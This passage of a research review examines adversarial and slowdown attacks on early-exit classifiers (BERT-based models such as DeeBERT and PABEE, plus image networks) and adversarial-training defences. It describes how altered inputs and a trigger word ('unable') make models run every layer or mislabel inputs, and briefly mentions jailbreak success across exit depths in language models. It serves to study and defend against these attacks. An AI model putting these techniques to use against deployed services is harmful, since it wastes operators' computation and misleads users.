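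WAFFLE's texts caused errors in a second model even when they hardly slowed it. On QQP, the texts generated to slow PABEE on BERT had little effect on the speed of PABEE on ALBERT, but they lowered its accuracy from 91% to 74%. On MNLI, they lowered its accuracy from 85% to 22%, below the 30% accuracy of the BERT model that WAFFLE had attacked. An attacker could therefore cause many errors in a model by running a slowdown attack on a copy of it, even if the resulting texts don't slow the real model.

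A third option is a trigger, a word that slows the model when the attacker adds it to any text. Coalson and colleagues tried 1,000 random words from BERT's vocabulary at the start of SST-2 reviews and chose "unable", which caused the most slowdown. Adding it once reduced efficacy by 9% and accuracy by 14%, while adding it three times reduced efficacy by 18% and accuracy by 3%. This attack is far weaker than altering each text separately. "Unable" is mildly negative, which may be why it affects a sentiment classifier.

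### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

Coalson and colleagues examined 100 of the QQP texts that slowed DeeBERT the most. The subject and verb no longer agreed in 84 of them, and the name of a person, place or other entity had changed in 31. One attack on SST-2 turned "a cut-and-paste job" into "a cut-and-paste worked" and moved the exit from layer 7 to layer 12. In a QNLI example, "devoted" became "devoting" in a sentence about a world's fair that "devoted a building to electrical exhibits".

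A reader would notice these errors but could often still work out the meaning. Other changes damage the meaning more. In an RTE example, "Mount Olympus" became "Install Olympus", and in an MNLI example, "I'll make him straight" became "I'll implement him consecutive", which has no clear meaning. The correct label for such a pair is hard to determine.

The transfer result on MNLI adds to this doubt. The ALBERT model, which the attacker never consulted, scored 22% on texts crafted against BERT, while random guessing among the three categories would score about 33%. Many of the altered texts may now deserve a different label, or the two models may share the same weaknesses. Human judgements of the altered texts would help to separate these explanations.

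Bad grammar can't fully explain the slowdown, since texts from TextFooler and A2T have similar grammatical mismatches but slowed the models much less. Coalson and colleagues also found no relationship between the share of words changed and the number of extra layers in 100 attacked texts each from MNLI and QQP. Their explanation is that both kinds of attack move texts away from the language BERT learned from, but only WAFFLE lowers the model's confidence in every category.

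Chen and colleagues used a sentence encoder to compare original SST-2 reviews with versions altered by SAME. The average cosine similarity between their vectors was 0.89 for word changes and 0.96 for character changes. In one review, the attack only misspelled "but" as "bujt", which kept the early layers from detecting the contrast while leaving the meaning clear to a reader.

The word-level similarity score is weaker evidence that the reviews kept their sentiment. Changing one word can remove or reverse a review's sentiment while leaving most of the text the same, and SAME doesn't require replacements to be synonyms. Chen and colleagues also report the similarity for SAME but not for SAME+, which chooses texts partly because the model misclassifies them. Some of the drop to 24.1% and 20.1% on SST-2 may therefore come from reviews whose sentiment changed. The character-level figures of 40.4%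 and 45.4% are safer estimates, since the intended word is still obvious in most misspellings.

With full access to the model, SlowBERT produced texts for ALBERT on SST-2 that had an average similarity of 0.63 to 0.76 to the originals. Zhang and colleagues measured similarity with a different encoder, so these numbers aren't comparable with SAME's. In their results, looser exit rules required more edits. The attack took an average of 12 single-character edits per review at a confidence threshold of 0.85 and 9 at 0.95.

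An attacker who only wants to waste computation doesn't need to preserve the text's meaning, because nonsense that reaches layer 12 takes as much computation as a well-written review that gets that far. Preserving meaning matters when the attacker also wants a wrong label, or when people will read the text, as with a fake news story that has to get past a filter.

### Later attacks and deployed systems

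Later research on slowdown attacks covers other ways of saving computation. Gu and colleagues describe attacks on language models that skip unimportant words, in which altered inputs raised computation two to three times. Other attacks target mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their parts. *Speedbumps* (2026) deals with attacks on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next words and a large one checks them. These attacks cause the large model to reject the drafts.

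An attacker can slow down text-generating models more than early-exit classifiers, because a generating model's computation grows with the length of its output. Gu and colleagues cite a report of one harmless-looking prompt that led a reasoning model to produce tens of thousands of tokens. An early-exit classifier always finishes by its last layer, which limits the slowdown. Gu and colleagues credit SAME with slowdowns of up to 5x, but the fastest model in Chen and colleagues' main results ran at 3.56x the full model's speed before the attack. The slowdown in those results therefore can't have exceeded 3.56x.

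Both recent surveys mention an attack on a service in public use. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) identifies the service as Microsoft Azure's translator, whose response time researchers increased by a factor of 6,000. Gu and colleagues report that it rose from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. The translator generates text and isn't an early-exit classifier, so we can infer little from this result about DeeBERT or PABEE. Neither survey appears to record an attack by researchers or criminals on an early-exit text classifier in public use.

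Slowdown attacks may also have less effect in practice than in the laboratory. Gu and colleagues describe an independent retest of four such attacks on models that detect objects in images. The attacks didn't transfer between versions or sizes of the model, and realistic software limits removed much of their effect. No comparable retest of WAFFLE, SAME or SlowBERT seems to exist.

Gu and colleagues argue that the harm depends on the whole service as well as the model, including how much of the response time the model accounts for, how much spare capacity the operator has, and whether slow requests hold up other users. An operator with enough servers to run every text at full depth would lose only the savings from early exit. An operator with only enough servers for the average load could face growing queues, even though each attacked text takes no more computation than it would on an ordinary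 BERT.

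## Robustness by depth in image classifiers and generative models

Experiments on image classifiers address some of the questions that the text studies leave open. Researchers have compared early-exit image networks with full-depth ones under similar attacks, and have attacked individual exits to find the weakest one. Most of this work is several years old. A 2021 survey of early-exit networks by Laskaridis and colleagues listed only two papers on adversarial robustness, both about images.

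An attacker alters an image by slightly changing the colour values of its pixels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, a common limit on each change is 8/255 of the full range, or about 3%, so the picture looks much the same to a person. The usual white-box search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It calculates how each pixel affects the loss, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times without exceeding the limit.

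### Attacks on one exit and on all exits

In *Triple Wins*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) added exits to three image networks and used an entropy threshold to decide when to exit. They attacked these networks in three ways. A single attack raises the loss at one chosen exit, and an average attack raises the average loss over all the exits. A max-average attack makes a single attack for each exit and keeps the one that raises the average loss most.

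Suppose a network has three exits. An attack on exit 1 produces losses of 6, 1 and 0.5 at the three exits, an attack on exit 2 produces 2, 5 and 2, and an attack on exit 3 produces 0.5, 2 and 5. The average losses are 2.5, 3 and 2.5, so the max-average attack uses the image made against exit 2.

Without a defence, every attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 1%, so the networks can only be usefully compared after adversarial training. Hu and colleagues trained the full-depth networks on ordinary PGD attacks and the early-exit networks on max-average attacks. Each pair of figures in the table gives accuracy before and after an attack. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

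| Network and dataset | Full depth | Early exit | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 99.5% → 96.3% | 99.5% → 96.4% | 34% |
| ResNet-38, CIFAR-10 | 83.6% → 42.3% | 83.8% → 43.3% | 27% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 84.4% → 46.9% | 84.9% → 47.0% | 30% |

Early exit saved about 30% of the computation with no apparent loss of robustness. The evidence that it improved robustness is much weaker. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the early-exit ResNet-38 classified 103 more correctly than the full-depth version, and the early-exit MobileNetV2 classified 7 more. The early-exit and full-depth versions were also trained differently, and the comparison doesn't include the early-exit networks with their exits switched off, so it can't separate the effect of stopping early from the effect of training with several exits.

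The figures for early exit are the lowest that any single attack produced across the whole test set, out of nine attacks for ResNet-38 and five for the other two networks. They aren't a true worst case, because a real attacker could try every attack on each image and keep any that worked. Hu and colleagues also kept the search short, at 20 steps on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues started with 500 steps when they re-evaluated Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence, and the extra steps probably helped because that defence adds random noise.

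The results for ResNet-38 under different kinds of training say more about early exits. All the networks in this table have early exits.

| Attack | No adversarial training | Trained on last-exit attacks | Trained on max-average attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 83.7% | 83.8% |
| Single, exit 1 | 0.1% | 12.0% | 69.7% |
| Single, exit 2 | 0.0% | 5.6% | 63.1% |
| Single, last exit | 0.1% | 42.7% | 49.8% |
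| Average | 0.0% | 9.1% | 43.3% |
| *Computation saved* | 63% | 39% | 27% |

The middle column is strong evidence that early exits can be the weak point. This network kept 42.7% accuracy against an attack on the last exit, about the same as the full-depth ResNet-38, but only 5.6% against an attack on exit 2. With the same weights, accuracy would probably have been far higher than 5.6% if every image had gone to the last layer, because training had prepared the last exit for attacks. Hu and colleagues explain that the attacked images left through exits that training had protected less well. The weakness was milder in MobileNetV2, which kept 35.2% accuracy under the worst attack.

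Testing this ResNet-38 only with attacks on its last exit would have missed the problem. Training on max-average attacks largely fixed it, but the speed-up fell from 2.7x in the undefended network to 1.4x. Hu and colleagues suggest that images have to pass through more layers of a well-defended network before its classifiers are confident enough to stop.

They also compared early exit with pruning, which permanently removes parts of a network. When both used adversarial training and about the same amount of computation, the early-exit ResNet-38 was over two points more accurate under attack than the pruned one. This fits the finding that a six-layer BERT was slightly less robust than the full model. Choosing the depth for each input seems to preserve more robustness than shrinking the network for all inputs.

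### Wrong answers at both ends of the network

DeepSloth was the first slowdown attack on image networks with several exits. Hong and colleagues first tried the average attack from *Triple Wins* on an undefended VGG-16. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89% to 10%, but efficacy, which is higher when images exit earlier, rose from 0.77 to 0.85. The early classifiers had become confident in wrong labels, so the images exited slightly sooner.

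DeepSloth instead pushes every classifier towards a uniform prediction. On the same VGG-16, this lowered efficacy to 0.01 and accuracy to 13%. Hong and colleagues could also control accuracy separately from efficacy by making the target distribution slightly favour one label. Favouring the right label kept accuracy at 81% with an efficacy of 0.02, while favouring a wrong one cut accuracy to 4% with an efficacy of 0.01.

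These attacks all targeted the same trained VGG-16. The average attack caused errors on images that mostly exited early, while the most harmful version of DeepSloth caused errors on images that nearly all went through the whole network. Neither exiting early nor running every layer protected this network from an attacker with full access.

The slowdown matters most when a developer splits a network between a small device and a server. In Hong and colleagues' example, the device normally sent 5% of CIFAR-10 images to the server. DeepSloth raised this to 96%, and the average delay rose from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds. Adversarial training helped only partly, raising VGG-16's efficacy under DeepSloth to about 0.32. Training on PGD images also lowered efficacy on clean images from 0.77 to between 0.53 and 0.61.

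### Do attacks transfer between early-exit and full-depth networks?

An attacker without access to a network's parameters can train a substitute on its outputs, attack the substitute, and send the resulting images to the real network. Haque and Yang tested this with VGG-16, ResNet-56 and MobileNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On average, images made using early-exit substitutes fooled full-depth targets more often than images made using full-depth substitutes fooled early-exit targets. They found the same pattern with another attack and on Tiny ImageNet.

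Haque and Yang conclude that early-exit networks are more robust, but reversing the direction of the attack changes the substitute used to generate the images as well as the target. Early-exit networks may therefore be better substitutes rather than more robust targets. Haque and Yang also found that using them as substitutes generated attack images more efficiently and effectively. A fairer test would send the same images, generated from one substitute, to the same target with early exit on and off.

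The result suggests that an attacker who wrongly assumes the target always runs at full depth may do somewhat worse. This is weak protection, since the attacker could switch to an early-exit substitute.

When Haque and Yang attacked the last layer directly, more than 77% of the images had a changed label at the first exit, so stopping there would have avoided few of the errors. The first exit did better against images made with a substitute model. On CIFAR-10, more than 45% of these images did not change the label at VGG-16's first exit, but on CIFAR-100 the figure was below 30% for all three networks.

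VGG-16's first exit comes after only two layers, earlier than in the other networks, and Haque and Yang recommend placing the first exit early for this reason. The evidence for this advice is thin because it comes from only three networks, which differ in many other ways. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (Siddiqui and Breuel, 2021) gives evidence against it. Siddiqui and Breuel retrained different parts of VGG and ResNet networks with and without attacked images, and found that the vulnerability lay in the layers that extract low-level features. Retraining only the later layers didn't make the networks robust. If the early layers are the vulnerable ones, an input that leaves at an early exit still passes through them.

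### An attack that spares the last layer

Haque and Yang then designed Early Attack, which tries to change the label at every early exit while keeping the label at the last exit unchanged. One part of its loss rewards a large gap at the last exit between the probability of the original label and those of the other labels, and the other part penalises any probability that the exits give to the original label. The search minimises a weighted sum of these two parts and the size of the change to the image.

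The attack succeeded on 86% to 97% of CIFAR-100 images, depending on the network. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 81% of images for ResNet-56, 35% for VGG-16 and 11% for MobileNet. PGD and a simpler one-step attack almost never met both conditions.

The successful attacks show that adding exits can create errors that the same weights would not make at full depth. However, the success rates are an upper limit on how often this would happen, because they ignore the exit rule. Suppose the network exits early only when the top probability is above 0.9, and every early classifier assigns a probability of 0.6 to a wrong label. The network then continues to the last layer and returns the original label, but the attack still counts as a success.

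The failures suggest that it is harder to make exits disagree when they are close together. MobileNet's last two exits are only two layers apart, and on the failed images both usually kept the original label. Haque and Yang therefore recommend using more exits. This would make it harder to fool every exit except the last, but an attacker who only wants a wrong answer needs to fool only the exit that the network uses.

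Early Attack also transferred poorly between networks. When CIFAR-10 images it had made using VGG-16 were given to MobileNet, the final label stayed the same in 85% of cases, but the label changed at an average of less than one early exit.

### Natural noise

Noise, blur, snow and fog also make images harder to classify, but they aren't designed to exploit a particular network. In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions*, Mehra, Seto and colleagues (2022) tested jointly trained VGG-16 and ResNet-56 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images altered by 15 such corruptions.

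One study compared three exit rules with the last layer of the same network, so the weights were identical. One rule used confidence, one used patience, and one checked whether the network gave the same label to similar training images. On corrupted images, these rules saved computation and were about one point more accurate than the last layer.

An ideal rule that always stops at the first correct classifier would do much better. On corrupted CIFAR-10, it gave ResNet-56 an accuracy of 80.1% with 44% of the computation, while a separately trained full-depth ResNet-56 scored 66.7%. As with the earlier measurements of overthinking, the 80.1% counts lucky guesses and cannot be achieved in practice. Corruption also widened the gap between the ideal rule and the real ones by an average of five points.

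Mehra and colleagues divide the real exit rules' avoidable errors into two kinds. Suppose a network's seven classifiers are, in order, wrong, wrong, right, right, wrong, right and right. Stopping at the second is underthinking, because the network would have been right by continuing to the third. Stopping at the fifth is overthinking, because the network has already passed a correct answer. A stricter threshold reduced underthinking but increased overthinking, so it didn't close the gap.

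Mehra and colleagues blame poor calibration, since the classifiers' confidence predicted their accuracy less well on corrupted images. Training with AugMix, which mixes distorted copies of each image and rewards consistent predictions, improved calibration and reduced both kinds of error.

However, calibration may not be the best way to improve exit decisions. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) tested an early-exit ResNet-34, trained on photographs, on other image styles such as drawings and paintings. Calibration made the confidence scores more accurate even on the unfamiliar styles, but the paper's alternative method outscored calibration in 10 of 15 cases.

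Under natural noise, early exit was about as accurate as full depth on the same weights. The fall to 5.6% in *Triple Wins* probably happened more because the attack targeted an unprotected exit than because shallow classifiers are fragile in general. For text, the equivalent distinction is between accidental typos and words that an attacker chooses by querying the model. Testing with random typos or synonyms would help judge everyday reliability, but it could miss the weaknesses that an attacker would look for.

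### Early exit in generative models

In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) reported that attacks on safety training succeeded less often at shallow exits, though the size of the difference depended strongly on the base model.

Other work uses early exit to limit the harm from wrong or misleading context, which is material that a user supplies along with a question, such as a document or a few worked examples. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) builds on the finding that language models overthink in such cases. With misleading examples, accuracy peaks at an intermediate layer and falls in later ones.

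Wynn and colleagues' model stops at the first layer where the top probability reaches a threshold. If no layer reaches it, the model answers the question without using the context. To choose the threshold, they subtract the error without context from the error with context on a set of calibration questions, and require the average difference to stay below a limit.

For example, suppose context corrects 10 of 100 answers and makes 8 correct ones wrong. The average change in error is (8 − 10)/100 = −0.02, which is within a limit of 0.05. An earlier method counted every improvement as zero, which would give 0.08 and rule out the threshold. The actual procedure also leaves a margin for chance. It requires losses between 0 and 1, so Wynn and colleagues add 1 to each difference and halve the result, which turns the limit of 0.05 into 0.525. Counting the improvements let their models run 53% fewer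 layers on average at this limit, across eight tasks with worked examples.

The average risk stayed within the chosen limits on these tasks and on one question-answering task. On the question-answering task, the model ignored the context for 3.0% of questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of those with helpful ones. When it ignored a misleading passage, the answer without context was better than the early-exit answer 71% of the time.

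These results support the idea that stopping early can avoid harm that develops in later layers of a language model. But Wynn and colleagues had to forbid exits in the first half of the layers, because early layers often gave wrong answers with high confidence. In PABEE, a patience of 6 similarly prevents exits in the first few layers.

The method would be hard to use against word substitution because the altered text is the classifier's whole input, so the classifier can't ignore it. The guarantee also assumes that future inputs resemble the calibration questions, and Wynn and colleagues warn that it covers the average case and not particular worst-case prompts, which are what an attacker searches for.

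### What carries over to word substitution

Image attacks can make much finer changes than word substitutions can. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 pixels with three values each), and an attack limited to changes of 8/255 can set each value to up to 17 levels. That allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered images, compared with about 10³⁴ altered versions of the 20-word review in Yoo and Qi's calculation. An attack such as Early Attack has to satisfy many conditions at once, and a short text may have no set of synonyms that does so, so the attack's success rates on images are a poor guide to how it would perform on BERT.

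Text attackers still have some control over individual exits. The SAME attack makes neighbouring BERT classifiers disagree by changing at most 10% of the words. Early Attack's approach might therefore work on some texts, especially if the attacker can use any word rather than only synonyms.

Attacks on text are also harder to guide with gradients. PGD can make a tiny change to an image, recalculate the gradient and adjust its direction, but replacing a word is a larger jump whose effect the gradient may predict badly. This makes it harder to tell whether a failed attack on text means that the model is robust or that the search was poor. A changed prediction on a photograph is nearly always an error, because a 3% change in colour rarely alters what the photograph shows, but replacing a word can change the correct label.

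The results about particular layers may also not hold for text. An early layer in the image networks uses only a small patch around each pixel, while attention lets BERT's first layer combine words from anywhere in the text. For text, the share of attacks that already change the first exit's output could be higher or lower than 77%.

The *Triple Wins* results are more relevant to Zhou and colleagues' ensemble argument for PABEE. The average attack, which tries to fool all the classifiers at once, cut the undefended ResNet-38's accuracy to 0.01%. That network used an entropy rule rather than patience, but the result shows that fooling several classifiers together isn't necessarily difficult for an attacker who can target them all. Training can make this harder, as *NEO-KD* does by reducing the transfer of attacks between exits.

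The testing method transfers to text classifiers better than the numerical results do. A researcher could run TextFooler on one DeeBERT model four times, using scores from the layer 3 classifier, the layer 6 classifier, the last classifier, and the average of all twelve in turn. With the weights held fixed, testing every altered text with early exit on and off would then show whether the early classifiers are the weak point.

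## Adversarial training of early-exit models

Developers usually make a classifier resist word substitutions through adversarial training, in which they attack the model as it trains and teach it the correct labels for the altered texts. Two research groups have tried this on early-exit text classifiers. Coalson and colleagues call it ineffective against slowdown attacks, while Chen and colleagues found that it restored part of the lost speed.

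### How adversarial training works for text

Yoo and Qi designed the A2T attack for use in training. They first train the model for one pass through the original texts. Before each of three further passes, they attack the current model until they have altered versions of 20% of the training texts, skipping any text on which the attack fails. They then train the model on the original and altered texts together, weighting the two losses equally.

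Yoo and Qi generate the altered texts between passes through the training data, not for every small batch as developers of image classifiers usually do, because running the classifier alongside the attack's sentence-similarity network takes too much memory. In their test on long film reviews, attacking more than 20% of the texts didn't make the model further robust.

"Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models" tested A2T, an adversarial training method, on a full-depth BERT without early exits. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against an ordinary BERT and one trained with A2T.

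| Dataset | A2T: ordinary → trained | TextFooler: ordinary → trained |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 42.9% → 12.7% | 85.0% → 66.0% |
| MR (short film reviews) | 20.9% → 13.2% | 91.6% → 90.6% |
| Yelp | 25.4% → 11.5% | 55.9% → 57.9% |
| SNLI | 53.3% → 15.6% | 97.5% → 92.2% |

Adversarial training with A2T protected BERT well against A2T attacks, but it hardly helped against TextFooler except on IMDB. Accuracy on the original texts changed by at most about half a point.

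Adversarial training has to be tested by running the attack again on the trained model, because reusing texts that fooled the original model can make the defence look much better. Yoo and Qi also gave their adversarially trained BERT the altered texts that TextFooler had used to fool the ordinary BERT. The trained model classified 94% of those from IMDB and 58% of those from MR correctly. But when TextFooler searched for new altered texts against the trained model, it succeeded on 66% of attempts on IMDB and 91% on MR.

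### Which exits to attack and which to train

A full-depth model has one output, so the attack and the training both use the loss at that output. In an early-exit model with twelve classifiers, the developer has to choose which classifier to attack and which ones to train on the altered text.

The choice of which exit to attack during training matters, at least for images. When Hu and colleagues trained a network on attacks against its last exit, the early exits remained easy to fool. A2T could take the gradient it uses to rank words from the last classifier, from the classifier where the text exits, or from the average loss over all twelve classifiers. Each option could rank the words differently and produce different training texts.

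*NEO-KD* describes the typical training method for image models, which adds up the losses of all the exits on both the original and the altered input. Every classifier therefore trains on every attack, including those that targeted other exits.

DeeBERT's two-stage training makes adversarial training harder. If the developer uses altered texts only in the first stage, the layers learn to resist attacks on the last classifier, but the second stage still fits the other eleven classifiers to unaltered texts. If the developer uses them only in the second stage, the layers are already frozen and can't adapt. Each internal classifier is a single linear layer, which probably can't undo much of the damage an attack does to the features it receives. A developer who keeps the two stages would probably need altered texts in both.

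### Training PABEE at a fixed patience

Coalson and colleagues trained PABEE on RTE and SST-2, attacking 20% of the texts in each batch with either A2T or the A2T version of WAFFLE. They then tested the trained models against TextFooler and the TextFooler version of WAFFLE, which are both stronger than the attacks used in training.

The table also includes their results for PABEE without adversarial training. The last column gives the approximate average number of layers, converted from efficacy on unaltered texts.

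| Task | Trained on | Patience | Original accuracy | After TextFooler | After WAFFLE | Layers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Original texts only | 6 | 79% | 34% | 57% | 9.6 |
| | A2T | 6 | 81% | 8% | 60% | 12.0 |
| | A2T | 2 | 72% | 24% | 59% | 10.9 |
| | WAFFLE | 6 | 78% | 7% | 56% | 12.0 |
| | WAFFLE | 2 | 53% | 53% | 53% | 4.7 |
| SST-2 | Original texts only | 6 | 93% | 22% | 50% | 8.1 |
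| | A2T | 6 | 92% | 5% | 59% | 12.0 |
| | A2T | 2 | 89% | 10% | 56% | 11.5 |
| | WAFFLE | 6 | 92% | 6% | 61% | 12.0 |
| | WAFFLE | 2 | 90% | 7% | 57% | 11.9 |

At a patience of 6, all four trained models had an efficacy of 0.04, so almost no text exited early and WAFFLE couldn't slow the models down any further. Lowering the patience to 2 recovered little speed, except in one RTE model that had stopped working properly.

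The adversarially trained models were also easier to fool with TextFooler. On SST-2 at a patience of 6, TextFooler succeeded on about 95% of the reviews that the A2T-trained model had classified correctly, compared with about 76% for the ordinary PABEE model.

Depth alone therefore did not protect these models. Nearly every text went through all twelve layers and got its label from the last classifier, yet TextFooler almost always changed that label. This matches Yoo and Qi's results for short film reviews, where TextFooler succeeded 91% of the time against a full-depth BERT trained with A2T.

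Adversarial training also changed the weights and may have made the last classifier more vulnerable to TextFooler, so the comparison doesn't show that early exits protected the ordinary PABEE model.

### Did the internal classifiers stop working?

The speeds at a patience of 2 are strange. A text exits once three consecutive classifiers give it the same label, and both tasks have only two labels. If all twelve classifiers guessed at random, texts would exit at about layer 6.4 on average. The trained models for SST-2 used 11.5 and 11.9 layers, so their neighbouring classifiers agreed less often than random guesses would.

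One possible explanation is that each internal classifier gave nearly every text the same label, and that this label varied between layers. For example, if the first six classifiers always output positive, positive, negative, negative, positive and negative, no text could exit in the first six layers at a patience of 2. This could happen if adversarial training updated the shared layers and the last classifier but not the internal classifiers. Coalson and colleagues don't say which exit their training attack targeted or which classifiers learned from the altered texts.

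The same explanation fits the RTE result, where one model's accuracy was 53% both before and after each attack and its efficacy stayed at 0.65. RTE's two labels are about equally common, so a model that always predicts the same label scores about 50%, and no attack can change its prediction. If three neighbouring classifiers near layer 5 always predicted the same label, nearly every text would exit there with that label.

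The last classifier could still have worked normally, because a model trained in the same way scored 78% on RTE at a patience of 6, where every text reached layer 12. If Coalson and colleagues used the same weights at both settings, only the early classifiers had collapsed. If they trained a separate model for each setting, one of those models may have collapsed entirely.

This also casts doubt on the apparent benefit of a lower patience. On RTE, reducing the patience of the A2T-trained model from 6 to 2 raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 8% to 24%, but some texts may have exited at classifiers that ignored their input. Word substitutions cannot change the predictions of such classifiers, but those predictions are useless. Measuring the accuracy of each internal classifier on unaltered texts would show whether this happened.

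### Training at a matched speed

Chen and colleagues generated an altered version of every training text and trained a new model on an equal mix of original and altered texts. They then adjusted the new model's entropy threshold or patience until it ran at the original model's speed, and attacked it with SAME. The table shows the speed-ups. PABEE used ALBERT as its backbone, and DeeBERT used BERT.

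| Training texts | MRPC, DeeBERT | MRPC, PABEE | RTE, DeeBERT | RTE, PABEE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only, no attack | 1.98x | 3.45x | 1.71x | 1.85x | 2.25x |
| Original only, under SAME | 1.09x | 1.32x | 1.08x | 1.20x | 1.17x |
| TextFooler, under SAME | 1.39x | 2.30x | 1.26x | 1.37x | 1.58x |
| PWWS, under SAME | 1.32x | 1.87x | 1.09x | 1.41x | 1.42x |
| SAME, under SAME | 1.36x | 3.20x | 1.22x | 1.34x | 1.78x |

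Training on TextFooler's altered texts raised the average speed-up under the SAME attack from 1.17x to 1.58x. (Chen and colleagues give the first figure as 1.18x, but their four results average 1.17x.) This recovered a little over a third of the speed lost to SAME, even though TextFooler isn't designed to slow models down.

Chen and colleagues conclude that training on texts from SAME protects models better than training on texts from standard attacks. That conclusion depends on PABEE's 3.20x on MRPC. In the other three columns, training on TextFooler's texts worked slightly better than training on SAME's. Without PABEE's MRPC result, the averages are 1.34x and 1.31x.

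They also don't report accuracy for any of the adversarially trained models. A classifier that gave every text the same label would keep its full speed under attack, as the broken RTE model did in the other experiment. Nothing suggests that this happened to PABEE on MRPC, but the speed results alone can't rule it out.

### Why the two studies disagree

The exit settings explain part of the disagreement. Suppose the classifiers in an ordinary PABEE model agree about an easy text from layer 2 onwards. With a patience of 6, the text exits at layer 8. After adversarial training, the classifiers agree only from layer 6 onwards. With the same patience, the text exits at layer 12, so the training appears to have removed the speed-up.

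If the developer lowers the patience to 2, the text exits at layer 8 again, so inference is as fast as it was before the training. However, only three classifiers now have to agree instead of seven, so more texts may exit with the wrong label. Chen and colleagues report only speed, so their results don't show any such increase in errors.

The settings can't fully explain the difference between the two groups' results. Coalson and colleagues tried a patience of 2, and their A2T-trained model for RTE still used 10.9 layers on average, compared with 9.6 for the ordinary model at a patience of 6. Its accuracy on unaltered texts was also 7 points lower. The only lower setting was a patience of 1, which they didn't try. Chen and colleagues used the same method, backbone and task, and could match the original speed as closely as a whole-number patience allows.

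The difference may therefore come from the training. Chen and colleagues retrained their models on an equal mixture of original and altered texts. They probably used the method's normal training procedure, which updates every internal classifier. Coalson and colleagues attacked a fifth of each batch and may have trained only the last classifier. A fair comparison would use one training procedure and plot accuracy against speed at several exit settings, with and without an attack.

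A third experiment suggests that defending against slowdown attacks can greatly reduce accuracy. Gu and colleagues describe a defence against SlowBERT that needs less computation and trains the model on texts in which about 20% of the words are randomly swapped or replaced with synonyms. It almost completely removed the slowdown, moving the average exit under attack from layer 11.49 to between 6.1 and 6.4, no later than the model's usual exit on unaltered texts. However, accuracy on unaltered texts fell by about 8 to 18 points.

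### Making exits fail in different ways

*NEO-KD* adds two losses to ordinary adversarial training. Both use distillation, which trains one prediction to imitate another. The first trains each exit's prediction for an attacked image to match the average of the predictions that the exit and its immediate neighbours make for the original image. The first and last exits have only one neighbour, so they learn from two predictions instead of three.

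The second loss is meant to make the exits less alike by giving each one different wrong categories to learn from. Suppose a network has three exits and four categories, the first of which is correct. The method might assign the second category to exit 1, the third to exit 2 and the fourth to exit 3. If exit 2 gives the four categories probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05 for the original image, the method keeps only 0.70 for the correct category and 0.15 for the assigned one. It rescales these to 0.82 and 0.18 so that they add up to 1, and uses them as exit 2's targets for the attacked image. The assignments change at random in each pass through the data.

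The table gives average accuracy over all exits under an attack that raises the average loss of every exit. All three methods use adversarial training, and the middle one also trains every exit to imitate the last exit.

| Dataset | Ordinary adversarial training | Imitating the last exit | NEO-KD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.0% | 39.7% | 44.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.6% | 28.3% | 30.6% |
| ImageNet | 25.6% | 23.6% | 30.0% |

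NEO-KD gained three to four points over ordinary adversarial training. Under the max-average attack from *Triple Wins*, it gained about 1.5 to 2.5 points on the same datasets. Accuracy on unaltered images barely changed on the two datasets for which the paper reports it. When each exit's prediction was combined with those of earlier exits, NEO-KD could also match the best accuracy of ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with about half the computation.

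NEO-KD's gains may not come from making the exits fail separately. On CIFAR-100, the average success rate of an attack on its target exit fell from 77% to 61%, while its success rate on the other exits fell from 24% to 20%. Attacks succeeded on other exits about a third as often as on their targets, both before and after. NEO-KD seems to have made each exit harder to attack successfully without much reducing the exits' tendency to share errors.

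Testing the two losses separately also leaves the cause uncertain. On CIFAR-10, the loss based on neighbouring exits alone raised accuracy under attack by about one point, the loss that assigns different wrong categories alone lowered it by one point, and the two together raised it by four.

The method would need changes to work on most of the text tasks discussed here. It gives each exit (C − 1)/L wrong categories, rounded down, where C is the number of categories and L the number of exits. For a 12-exit model, this is zero in two-category sentiment classification and reaches one only with 13 categories. With only two, all classifiers that mislabel a text must give it the same label. The loss based on neighbouring exits has no such limit, but no one appears to have tried it on text.

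### Better early exits are not necessarily more robust

Some research on early exit uses "robust" in a sense unrelated to attacks. In *RomeBERT*, Geng, Gao and colleagues (2021) use it to mean that training produces accurate early classifiers without harming the last one. They tested their models only on ordinary GLUE texts.

RomeBERT trains the whole network and all its classifiers together, and trains the internal classifiers to match the last one. When the training signals for the last classifier and the internal ones conflict, RomeBERT removes the conflicting part of the last classifier's signal. On SST-2, RomeBERT reached 90.6% accuracy in 27% of BERT's running time, while DeeBERT reached 90.5% in 47%.

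These improvements could make the model easier or harder to fool. More accurate early classifiers may better resist small changes to the text. But at least 60% of SST-2 reviews exited RomeBERT at layer 1 in the settings that Geng and colleagues plotted, so an attacker would often need to fool only one shallow classifier. Training the exits to imitate the last one may also make them share more errors, as it did in the image networks that *NEO-KD* tested.

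More recent research has improved early-exit training and adversarial training separately. *ACL* (2026) also used deeper exits to teach shallower ones and improved accuracy at most exits of a RoBERTa model, with the largest gains at the shallow ones. No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have trained an early-exit text classifier on attacked texts and measured both its accuracy and speed under attack.

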